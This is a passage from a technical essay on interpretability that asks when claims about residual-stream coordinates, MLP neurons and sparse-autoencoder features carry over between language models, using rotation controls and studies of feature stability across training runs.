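A coordinate with the same index in two models may do different things in each. In the comparison with the mathematical model, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. Trained objects also transferred unevenly. An adapter trained on the mathematical model raised the base model's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844 with all indices unchanged, but one trained on the base model raised the mathematical model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654. Transferred steering vectors for sentiment had about two thirds of the effect of vectors made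 on the target model.

If "coordinate 17 responds to French" is true of a base model, we know which coordinate to check in its instruction-tuned version. But we have to measure that coordinate again to find out whether the claim is true there too.

### Claims carried to a separately trained model

Between separate pretraining runs, most of the correspondence disappears. Sweeney compared two generations of Qwen in two sizes and two versions of TinyLlama. He kept a pair of coordinates only if the matching chose the same partner and the same sign on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and computer code. (For the larger Qwen models, he required agreement on a second sample of encyclopedia text as well.)

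| Models | Stable pairs | Share of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28 of 896 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 of 1,536 | 1.0% |
| TinyLlama, older run and v1.1 | 10 of 2,048 | 0.5% |

A strict filter is necessary because a matching algorithm always returns a full set of partners. When Sweeney shuffled the data to destroy any correspondence, the algorithm still returned a complete map. About half of the map's signs were negative, much as in a random relabelling.

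He then tested the stable pairs by intervention. In the smaller Qwen models, he pushed a coordinate by eight standard deviations, pushed its partner in the other model as the map specified, and correlated the resulting changes in the two models' logits on new text. For the ten pairs with opposite signs, the average correlation was 0.185, compared with −0.010 when he ignored the sign and 0.022 for a random coordinate. Using the fitted sign gave a higher correlation in all ten pairs, so the correspondence is probably real, but 0.185 is far too low for the paired coordinates to have the same function.

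A complete map fails between such models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the best signed permutation predicted new activations worse than simply guessing each coordinate's average. A rotation did better than guessing, and a regression free to mix and stretch coordinates did better still, accounting for 47% of the variation. What these two models share therefore lies mostly in combinations of coordinates. For a handful of tested pairs, we may carry over a claim about a single coordinate, preferably after an intervention. For the rest, we have to restate it as a claim about a direction or a subspace, and then look for evidence in the second model. (Whether agreement between models also shows that their axes are special is a separate question.)

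### Why the function cannot supply the map

Sweeney proves that no algorithm can find the right correspondence between two networks' coordinates using only the functions the networks compute. Suppose a rule takes two networks and returns a partner in the second for every coordinate of the first, and it pairs coordinate 17 with coordinate 305. We then swap coordinates 305 and 306 in the second network and adjust its weights so that its function stays the same. If the rule depends only on the functions, it must still return 305. But the old partner is now at 306, so a rule that follows coordinates through the swap must return 306.

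Let R be the map the rule returns, and relabel the second network by any admissible H. R must stay the same if the rule depends only on the function, but must become H⁻¹R if the rule follows the relabelling. Both can hold only if H changes nothing, so no rule can meet both requirements for a network with at least one nontrivial relabelling.

This doesn't rule out matching by correlation, because internal activations provide information that the function doesn't. Stored weights, a recorded map and a common ancestor also provide such information. Anyone who claims that coordinate 17 of one model corresponds to coordinate 305 of another should therefore state which of these the claim rests on. Less specific claims require less information. For example, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that if two models share a family of linear concepts, this family determines a common space through which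 we can transfer probes from one model to the other without pairing their coordinates.

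## Testing whether the network's own axes are special

Training may be more likely to produce one network than another that computes the same function. If training treats the axes in which the weights are stored as different from other directions, the trained network may carry traces of those axes, even where rotating them would not change its function. We can only look for these traces with statistics that change under rotation, and those statistics fail the invariance test wherever rotations are admissible.

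### Averaging football numbers

Measurement theorists have argued about a similar case since 1953, when Frederic Lord published his objection to Stevens as a story. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) retell it in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. A retired professor sells shuffled two-digit cloth numbers from a vending machine to the university's football teams. The sophomores buy theirs before the freshmen, who later complain that the sophomores are making fun of them for having low numbers.

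The professor consults a statistician, who compares the average of the freshmen's numbers with the average of the whole stock and finds a difference far too large for chance. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels. The statistician replies that the numbers "don't remember where they came from" and challenges him to draw more samples. Of the many samples the professor draws, only two have an average as low as the freshmen's, and he accepts that somebody tampered with the machine.

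Stevens's rules forbid this average. Labels can be replaced through any one-to-one substitution, so we could renumber the players to give the freshmen the higher average. Yet the calculation supported a sensible conclusion. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue against choosing statistics by scale type. They take Lord's point to be that whether an analysis is meaningful depends on the question it is supposed to answer.

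Zand Scholten and Borsboom agree that the question matters, but they deny that the story is a counterexample to Stevens. The professor's question was about the machine, not the players. The numbers are a nominal scale for distinguishing players, but their average measures how strongly the machine is biased towards low numbers. To show that this bias has an interval scale, they define combining two machines as drawing from them alternately. The average of the combined draws lies halfway between the two machines' averages, just as mixing equal volumes of water gives a temperature halfway between the original two. Changing the unit or the zero of the bias scale doesn't affect the statistician's conclusion, so the test is legitimate for the machine's bias.

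They also point out that the average detects only one kind of tampering. If the sophomores had removed all the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99, the expected average would not have changed, and the statistician would probably have found nothing wrong.

### From shirts to axes

The same distinction applies to a residual stream that we may rotate. If a claim is about what the network computes, the axes are only labels, and using a statistic that depends on them is like comparing players by their average shirt number. But to study how training produced these particular axes, we need a statistic that changes under rotation. A statistic that doesn't change would have the same value in every basis, so it couldn't show that the native basis is unusual.

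Training treats all directions alike if the random initial weights favour none of them and rotating the weights before a training step has the same effect as rotating them afterwards. Under this assumption, training is equally likely to produce a given network or any rotated copy of it. The native basis is then equivalent to a randomly rotated one, and a score computed in it should look like the scores from other random rotations. If we draw 99 random rotations, the native score has a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all.

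Plain gradient descent meets this condition, but Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, doesn't. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step, this leaves only the signs. Take two weights with gradient (3, 1), and leave out the minus sign and the step size. Gradient descent moves along (3, 1), and Adam along (1, 1). Now rotate the axes as in the earlier example with French and German text, so that the gradient becomes (2.6, −1.8):

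| | Step in the native basis | Step taken in the rotated basis, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) |

Adam produces a different network depending on which axes we use to store the weights. A network trained with Adam may therefore have special axes even if its architecture doesn't favor any, but we can't tell from the algebra how special they are.

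### The rotation control

To test whether the network's own axes are special, researchers choose a score that depends on the axes and compute it in the native basis. They compute it again after many random rotations, which preserve every distance between activation vectors. They also search for the rotation that gives the highest score. The random rotations show what scores to expect if the native axes are arbitrary, and the best rotation shows how high the score could go with any set of axes.

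Suppose the score is the highest correlation between a target, such as the sentiment of a text, and any single coordinate. If there are two independent coordinates with equal variance, and the first matches the target exactly, the score on the network's own axes is 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes each new coordinate an equal mixture of the old ones, and the score drops to 0.71. With 768 such coordinates, a random rotation would reduce the score to about 0.12. So if concepts each matched a single axis, and all axes varied equally, the control would produce a large drop.

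Researchers were testing whether a network's own axes are special before transformers existed. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single units of image classifiers with the images whose activations extended furthest along random directions in the same layer. The two sets seemed equally coherent to them, so they doubted that individual units were special. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues replaced this judgement by eye with a count of the units that matched labelled visual concepts. The number of matches fell as they gradually rotated the layer's axes, although the rotated activations held the same information.

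In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied the residual stream, where no nonlinearity favours the axes. If the axes were arbitrary, the kurtosis across coordinates should be close to 3, but they measured much higher values. After ruling out layer normalisation and rounding errors, they considered the Adam optimiser the most likely cause.

High kurtosis shows that some coordinates take extreme values, but not what those coordinates respond to or whether a second network would have similar ones. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes another test within a single network, which detects whether activations cluster around the special axes after training. We need to compare the network with something outside it to find out whether its axes recur.

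### Twelve language models

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three are Mamba models, which have a different design from transformers.

To compare two models, they ran both on 627 sentences and averaged the residual vectors over each sentence's tokens. Using 60% of the sentences, they matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of the other with which it had the highest absolute correlation. They then averaged the matched pairs' correlations on the held-out sentences. Several coordinates can have the same match, so the method also works for models of different widths. They left out the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special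 token, because the residual vectors of these tokens were many times longer than the others and had inflated the results.

Reordering the coordinates or reversing their signs doesn't change the score, as with Sweeney's matching by absolute correlation. Khosla and colleagues' earlier version of the method matched coordinates by signed correlation. De Varda and colleagues reached the same conclusions with that version, except that one result about the brain became marginal. In models with LayerNorm, we should also remove the arbitrary shift before computing correlations, since it can change them.

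They compared Pythia-160M with each of the 11 other models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average correlation was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The native basis scored higher in all 12 pairs. The two versions of Pythia-160M had the highest correlation, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

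They repeated the control with two other kinds of target. The first was brain activity, recorded from regions that respond to language while people read the same sentences in a scanner. The second was linguistic properties, such as whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, or how pleasant people find a word's meaning.

| Target | Native score minus random score | Cases in which native was higher |
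|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Membership of categories, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings of perceptual qualities | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
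| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The brain correlations are tiny, at 0.065 and 0.071 in the native basis, but the recordings are very noisy. Even the selected points in the brain had correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131 with their own earlier responses to the same sentences.

The consistency of these results is more impressive than their size, but the 12 pairs of models are not independent evidence. Every pair includes Pythia-160M, so a peculiarity of that model could affect them all. The other targets provide better evidence that the effect is general, as does a separate comparison of Pythia models in five sizes, each size with its own pair of random seeds.

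The same comparison shows that the effect arises during training. Before training, the native basis scored only 0.003 higher than a random rotation on average, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the architecture alone made the axes special, we would expect a clear difference at this point. By the end of training, the average difference was 0.014, and it had grown in all five model sizes. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps. In the four larger sizes, the native and rotated scores both peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, fell, and then partly recovered, while the gap between them slowly widened.

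### Sparse readouts and a much better basis

De Varda and colleagues also asked how many coordinates a linear probe needs. They trained probes for the linguistic properties and calculated the kurtosis of each probe's weights across coordinates, which is high when a few coordinates have most of the weight. Before training, they divided every coordinate by its standard deviation so that differences in scale alone would not make some weights larger than others. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotations.

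They suggest, but did not test, that such readouts may reduce interference because a model can update one group of coordinates without changing what the others represent.

The best rotation scored far higher than the native basis on every target. For the linguistic properties, a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks gave average correlations between 0.58 and 0.78. The gap was smaller for brain activity. Using all the points in the language regions, the scores were:

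| Sentences | Random rotation | Native basis | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

On both sets, the native basis is about a third of the way from a random basis to the best one. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the native axes "partially canonical".

The high optimum for the linguistic properties is less surprising given that the 16 tasks contain only 23 separate targets, while even the narrowest models have 768 coordinates. The search can point one axis at each target and leave hundreds unused, so it works much like training 23 linear probes that have to be perpendicular to each other. Its success shows that the properties have directions in the residual stream, but because the native basis scores lower than the optimum, these directions are mostly not single coordinates.

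### Networks for sight and sound, and MLP neurons

Native axes do much better in other systems. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) introduced this line of work by comparing sensory regions of the brain with networks trained on natural images and sounds. Axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. Measures of agreement between axes also separated models of the brain that scored almost the same on standard measures. De Varda and colleagues report that in the 2026 version of the study, the native axes of sensory cortex and vision networks came much closer to the best rotation than those of language models.

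One reason may be the nonlinearity. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether axes matter for performance. They trained 180 small image classifiers with an extra objective, either to match the axes of a reference network in one layer or to avoid them. The networks that matched the reference were more accurate for every layer they tried, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. However, their measure of agreement depends on the whole population of units as well as on single units, so avoiding the reference may also have pushed a network away from useful distances and angles. Robinson (2025), not the measurement theorist of that name, found that units resembling specialised parts of the brain depend on how a network is trained and not strictly on its architecture.

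In a transformer, the nonlinearity of the MLP neurons rules out rotations, so the architecture singles out the neurons' axes before training begins. This alone doesn't make the neurons informative. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that singling out axes encourages features to line up with them, but that features often don't.

The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced suggest that they line up fairly well in real models. Their circuits of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They were also about as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Neither alternative is a random rotation of the neurons, so this is not a rotation control. But a factor of a hundred is hard to explain if the neurons' axes are no better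 than others, and it contrasts sharply with the small effect in the residual stream.

The two effects may be connected. According to *Contravariance Theory*, the constraints of a hard task force networks towards similar axes. As de Varda and colleagues explain, the theory's result for single units requires a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately, so it predicts shared axes for MLP neurons but not for residual coordinates. They suggest that Adam transfers some of the effect from the neurons to the residual coordinates. Adam scales the update of each output weight separately, and if a residual coordinate ends up receiving most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to much the same texts as they do. If those neurons are similar across models, the residual coordinates would be too. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

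### Separate training runs that look randomly rotated

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the residual bases of separately trained transformers differ by a rotation that looks uniformly random. The evidence comes from a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks brackets, and from nine versions of Pythia-70M with different random seeds.

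McCann recorded the activations of two networks on the same texts and found the rotation R that brings one set closest to the other. If each coordinate played the same role in both networks, R would be close to the identity matrix I. For a random rotation in d dimensions, the distance between R and I is about √(2d), which is 32.00 for the 512 coordinates of Pythia-70M. McCann measured an average distance of 31.99 over 56 combinations of models and layers. The eigenvalues of R, which determine its rotation angles, were also distributed like those of random rotations.

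A sparse autoencoder trained on one Pythia model failed on the others when the rotation was ignored. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After McCann rotated the activations by R, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance.

That recovery is weaker evidence than it seems, because an autoencoder can score well on any activations with the right averages and covariances. On the small transformer, it explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise that matched the activations in both, almost as much as the 98 to 99% it explained for rotated activations. A better test is whether the autoencoder's features become active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from below 0.08 without the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. So a rotation captures a good part of what the models share, but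 the models are far from rotated copies of each other.

Another of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Autoencoders trained separately on different Pythia models had dictionary directions that matched without any rotation, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. Under a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among several thousand directions should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann takes the result as a warning that such cosines don't show whether an autoencoder will work on another model. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the cosines are so high.

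*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) supports the idea that the choice of basis is free. Oskin inserted fixed rotations into the residual stream of 125-million-parameter language models before training them, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He also drew a basis at random and trained models to use it in their earlier layers, again without loss of quality. In ordinary models trained from two random seeds, the two models' directions for the same concept were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be.

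### How both results can hold

De Varda and colleagues included Pythia-70M in their comparison across training, so the disagreement doesn't come from studying different kinds of model. Whether the results conflict depends on what McCann's measurements would show if the axes were shared.

Suppose two networks have exactly the same 512 axes, but each stores them in its own order. R is then a reordering. Its squared distance from the identity is

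‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 · (sum of R's diagonal entries).

The matrix for a reordering has a 1 on the diagonal for each coordinate that stays in place and a 0 for each one that moves. On average, a random reordering leaves one coordinate in place, so the distance is about √(1024 − 2) = 31.97. If the signs are also random, the distance is about 32.00. This measure would therefore barely distinguish identical axes in a different order from a random rotation.

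The eigenvalues don't help much either. When a reordering cycles L coordinates, the corresponding eigenvalues are spread evenly over all angles, and a random reordering of 512 coordinates usually consists of a few long cycles and some short ones. Like the average of the football numbers, both statistics fail to detect a kind of tampering that we care about. Nothing makes separate training runs store similar coordinates in the same places, so we shouldn't expect them to share an order.

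The distance from the identity is informative when two sets of weights have their coordinates in the same order. McCann compared an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia-70M run and found a distance of 16.81. By the formula above, the diagonal entries of R average 0.72, so most coordinates still point largely in their old directions after 140,000 more steps.

McCann also measured the distance from R to the nearest reordering, which could detect shared axes in any order. It was 29.6. The same algebra gives the average size of the entries of R that link matched coordinates:

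(1024 − 29.6²) / (2 × 512) ≈ 0.14.

This would be 1 for identical axes. The search picks the best partners it can find, and even in a random rotation the largest of the 512 entries in a row is typically about 0.13. Chance therefore explains most, perhaps all, of the 0.14. McCann attributes the whole reduction, from 32.0 to 29.6, to the search.

This result shows that separately trained Pythia models don't have mostly the same axes, but they could still have a slight tendency to share them. If every matched entry were larger by 0.01, the distance would shrink by only about 0.17. McCann's distances varied by only about 0.03 between pairs of models, so comparing them with the distances of simulated random rotations would easily reveal a difference of this size. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 29.6 is slightly smaller than random rotations would give.

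Forcing the relationship between the two networks into a single rotation may also hide axes they share. The calculation always returns a complete rotation, so noise largely determines the entries for directions in which the networks have little in common.

De Varda and colleagues looked for a much smaller effect, using a more sensitive method. They compared the native basis directly with random rotations, allowed coordinates to match in any order and with either sign, and averaged over hundreds or thousands of coordinates. If two bases are related by something very close to a random rotation, with a small preference for matching axes, this method can detect the preference but McCann's main statistics cannot. The few stable pairs of coordinates that Sweeney found between separately trained models are consistent with such a preference.

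Oskin's result is compatible with it too. A network may be able to learn equally well in any basis and still show traces of the basis in which Adam updated its weights.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis over residual coordinates | coordinates with extreme values in one network | special axes without extreme values |
| Best-match correlation, native against rotated | axes that recur in another network, in any order | axes that are special in only one network |
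| Distance of the fitted rotation from the identity | axes that two networks share in the same places | shared axes in a different order |
| Distance from the nearest reordering | largely shared axes in any order | slight preferences, unless we simulate random rotations |
| Training with an imposed rotation | whether quality depends on the choice of basis | whether ordinary training leaves traces of the native basis |

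Rotation controls also don't test for special directions that are not axes. The final layer assigns every word a direction, which ties the residual stream to the vocabulary in any basis. Guda (2026) reports in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that activations in 18 models are organised around the direction of the word the model is about to predict. This direction rotates with everything else, so we can make basis-free claims about it.

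### What this supports for a single coordinate

"Partially canonical" describes the average over a model's coordinates. An average difference of 0.021 could arise because every coordinate matches slightly better in the native basis, or because 5% of them improve by 0.42 each and the rest don't improve at all. So even if a model's axes are special on average, a particular one, such as residual coordinate 17, may be no more special than a random direction.

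A claim about coordinate 17 therefore needs a rotation control. Suppose we search 768 coordinates for the one that best separates French from English texts and find that coordinate 17 has a correlation of 0.45 with the language, measured on new texts. Because we chose it as the best of 768, we should compare it with the best of 768 coordinates in a randomly rotated basis, not with one random direction. We can rotate the activations, search the new coordinates in the same way, and repeat this for 99 random rotations. If the best correlations from these rotations range from 0.30 to 0.41, coordinate 17 correlates more strongly with the language than we would expect from the best axis of an arbitrary basis. If many of them exceed 0.45, "coordinate 17 responds to French" is still true of this checkpoint, but we could make an equally good claim about an axis in many other bases.

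We should also train a linear probe on all the coordinates. If the probe reaches 0.9, most of what the model represents about French lies outside coordinate 17, no matter how well that coordinate did compared with the random rotations. This is usual for the properties that de Varda and colleagues studied.

Passing the rotation control doesn't mean that coordinate 17 responds only to French. A unit may respond to several unrelated things and still carry more information about one of them than a random mixture of units would. The control also doesn't show that the model uses the coordinate. Testing that requires an intervention, such as replacing the coordinate's value.

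These results give a reason to search the native coordinates before trying arbitrary directions, especially for a probe that uses only a few coordinates. They are much weaker evidence that the same coordinate will appear in another model. Matched coordinates have an average correlation of 0.27, so one typically accounts for about 7% of the other's variation, compared with about 6% after a random rotation.

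The case for looking at single units is stronger for MLP neurons, because the architecture singles out their axes. But a rotation control is still useful, since a well-defined neuron may carry no more information about French than a random mixture of neurons in its layer.

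## Claims about features found by sparse autoencoders

Few concepts line up with single neurons or residual coordinates, so researchers train a second network to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and each entry of the dictionary is a feature. For a vector h taken from the model, feature i has the activation

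fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

and the SAE rebuilds h as

ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b.

The encoder vector eᵢ determines when the feature is active, and the dictionary vector dᵢ is what it contributes. Training looks for the values of eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and b that minimise the average over many tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero on any one token. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two newer variants. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations and need no penalty. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a learned threshold and penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

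A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't rely on the particular axes in which the model stores its activations, at least as far as rotations are concerned. But we have to choose its dictionary size, sparsity penalty, error measure, training text and the random seed for its starting weights.

### Order, units and rotations

The formula for ĥ has the same form as an MLP layer with ReLU neurons, so ĥ stays the same if we reorder the features, or if we multiply eᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number c and divide dᵢ by c.

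Multiplying a feature's activation by c and dividing its dictionary vector by c leaves the reconstruction unchanged but changes the sparsity penalty. A feature with activation 4 and a dictionary vector of length 1 has a penalty of 4λ. With c = 0.01, its activation is 0.04, its dictionary vector has length 100, and its penalty is 0.04λ. Training could therefore push the penalty towards zero without making anything sparser. The standard fix is to set the length of every dictionary vector to 1. A feature's activation then equals the length of the vector it contributes, so "feature 12 is more active than feature 30 on this text" is meaningful, although the same claim about two ReLU neurons is not. "Feature 12 has activation 7.3" is still not meaningful, because we can rescale the whole residual stream.

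Whether we can rescale features separately depends on the SAE variant. In a JumpReLU SAE, rescaling a feature along with its threshold doesn't change the number of active features, so the loss doesn't fix the units and only the length convention does. In a TopK SAE, we can't rescale features separately, because multiplying one activation by 10 may move it into the top k.

Now rotate the residual stream, replacing h with Gh. If we also replace eᵢ, dᵢ and b with Geᵢ, Gdᵢ and Gb, then

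(Geᵢ) · (Gh) = eᵢ · h and ‖Gh − Gĥ‖² = ‖h − ĥ‖².

The feature activations, the error, the penalty and the lengths of the dictionary vectors all stay the same. Sweeney proves this for signed permutations, and the algebra is identical for any rotation or reflection. The best dictionaries for the rotated model are therefore the rotated versions of the best dictionaries for the original. (A particular training run may still end up somewhere else, because Adam's steps depend on the axes.)

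Stretching is different because it can change which features an SAE learns. If h becomes Ah for some other invertible matrix A, we can keep every feature activation the same by replacing eᵢ, dᵢ and b with A⁻ᵀeᵢ, Adᵢ and Ab, but the squared error becomes ‖A(h − ĥ)‖², which weights some mistakes more heavily than before. Suppose French texts give the vector (2, 0), equally many German texts give (0, 3), and the SAE has one feature and no constant terms or penalty. A feature along the second axis rebuilds the German vectors and misses the French ones, with squared error 4. A feature along the first axis does the opposite, with squared error 9, so the German feature is better. If we triple the first axis, the French vector becomes (6, 0), the errors become 36 and 9, and the French feature is better.

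Absorbing the normalisation gains can change which features an SAE finds, depending on which activations it is trained on. The residual vectors stay the same, and although absorbing the gains makes it possible to rotate the residual stream, rotations don't affect the loss. But an SAE trained on the output of a normalisation layer receives vectors stretched by the gains unless someone has already absorbed them, so two people with the same model can find different features. With LayerNorm, an SAE trained on the residual stream must also reconstruct the mean of each vector's coordinates, which has no effect on the network's output, unless the software has centred the weights.

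Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, changed the scale of the axes by whitening the activations, which means rotating them onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Across 24 configurations of ReLU SAEs on two language models, whitening raised the average accuracy of probes that read a single feature from 0.757 to 0.812, while the share of variance that the SAEs explained fell from 0.813 to 0.772. They computed the sparsity penalty on whitened activations but the reconstruction error after undoing the whitening, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of rescaling alone. They also didn't match features between the two kinds of SAE, so we don't know which features changed.

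Whitening is another possible fix. Any two whitened versions of the same activations have the identity matrix as their covariance, so an invertible linear map between them must be a rotation or reflection. If we computed the whole loss on whitened activations, stretching the original axes would no longer matter. But every direction would then count equally, including those that contain mostly noise.

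### Index, direction and description

Take the claim "feature 4012 represents the Golden Gate Bridge", where 4012 is an invented index. It identifies the feature by a number and attaches a description to it, and behind the number stands a direction. These three labels behave differently:

| Label | If we reorder the dictionary | If we rotate the residual stream | If we train another SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
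| Index 4012 | becomes another number, such as 305 | stays 4012 | names an unrelated feature |
| Dictionary vector d | stays d | becomes Gd | may have no close counterpart |
| "Active on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge" | keeps its truth value | keeps its truth value | needs a new feature and a new test |

A feature's index is a convention, useful only to someone who has the same dictionary file, so naming the checkpoint now means naming both the model's weights and the SAE's.

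Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature has two directions, an encoder vector and a dictionary vector, and both can be transported between coordinate systems. The encoder vector transforms like a probe and the dictionary vector like a steering vector, so they follow the same rule only under rotations and reflections. If we transport both to a relabelled copy of the model, the feature activations are identical. For a further-trained model, we can only try the old directions and measure the result. When Sweeney applied an SAE trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B to that model's mathematics-trained descendant, the normalised error was 0.673 with the coordinates unchanged and between 0.817 and 1.115 after he fitted a map between the models.

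The description is meaningful because neither reordering nor rotation alters the feature's activations, but it is an empirical claim and can be false. The feature might also be active on other suspension bridges, or on fog, in texts that nobody looked at. Researchers usually have a language model write a description from texts on which the feature is active, then check how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new texts.

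A high score on that check is weaker evidence than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that descriptions of those features could also score highly. A good description shows that the feature is active on a recognisable set of texts, which can happen even in an untrained network.

### Same activations, different dictionaries

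The last column of the table covers arbitrary differences that no symmetry explains. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn dictionaries that fit them about equally well but differ by more than reordering or rescaling.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. To allow for reordering, they matched the features one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this criterion, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

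Comparing more runs finds matches for more features, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Some unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. So if one SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, we can't conclude that the model doesn't represent the bridge.

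Changing the dictionary size alters the features more systematically. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness with SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds something the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the dictionary now represents the same thing twice. Features tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

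Larger dictionaries are more complete, but the penalty makes them less atomic. Suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). A dictionary with a feature for each reconstructs (1, 1) exactly, with two activations of 1 and a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a single feature for blue squares, along (1, 1)/√2, also reconstructs it exactly, but with one activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If the dictionary is large enough, the loss is therefore lower with a feature for every combination of colour and shape, even if the model treats the two as independent.

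To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of an existing one. The second SAE had 2,304 features, used about four per vector and explained 55% of the vectors' variance. It broke down the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time. "The model has a feature for Einstein" may therefore be true of a large dictionary and false of a small one, even if neither dictionary is defective.

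Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some dictionary vector there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference:

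| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the sum penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Unstable features were active less often, but even deleting four times as many of them to compensate damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

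Individual unstable features seldom reappeared in other runs, but the subspaces they spanned did. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with a small simulation. They built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 pointing in all directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of vectors cover a plane equally well, and each run found a different set.

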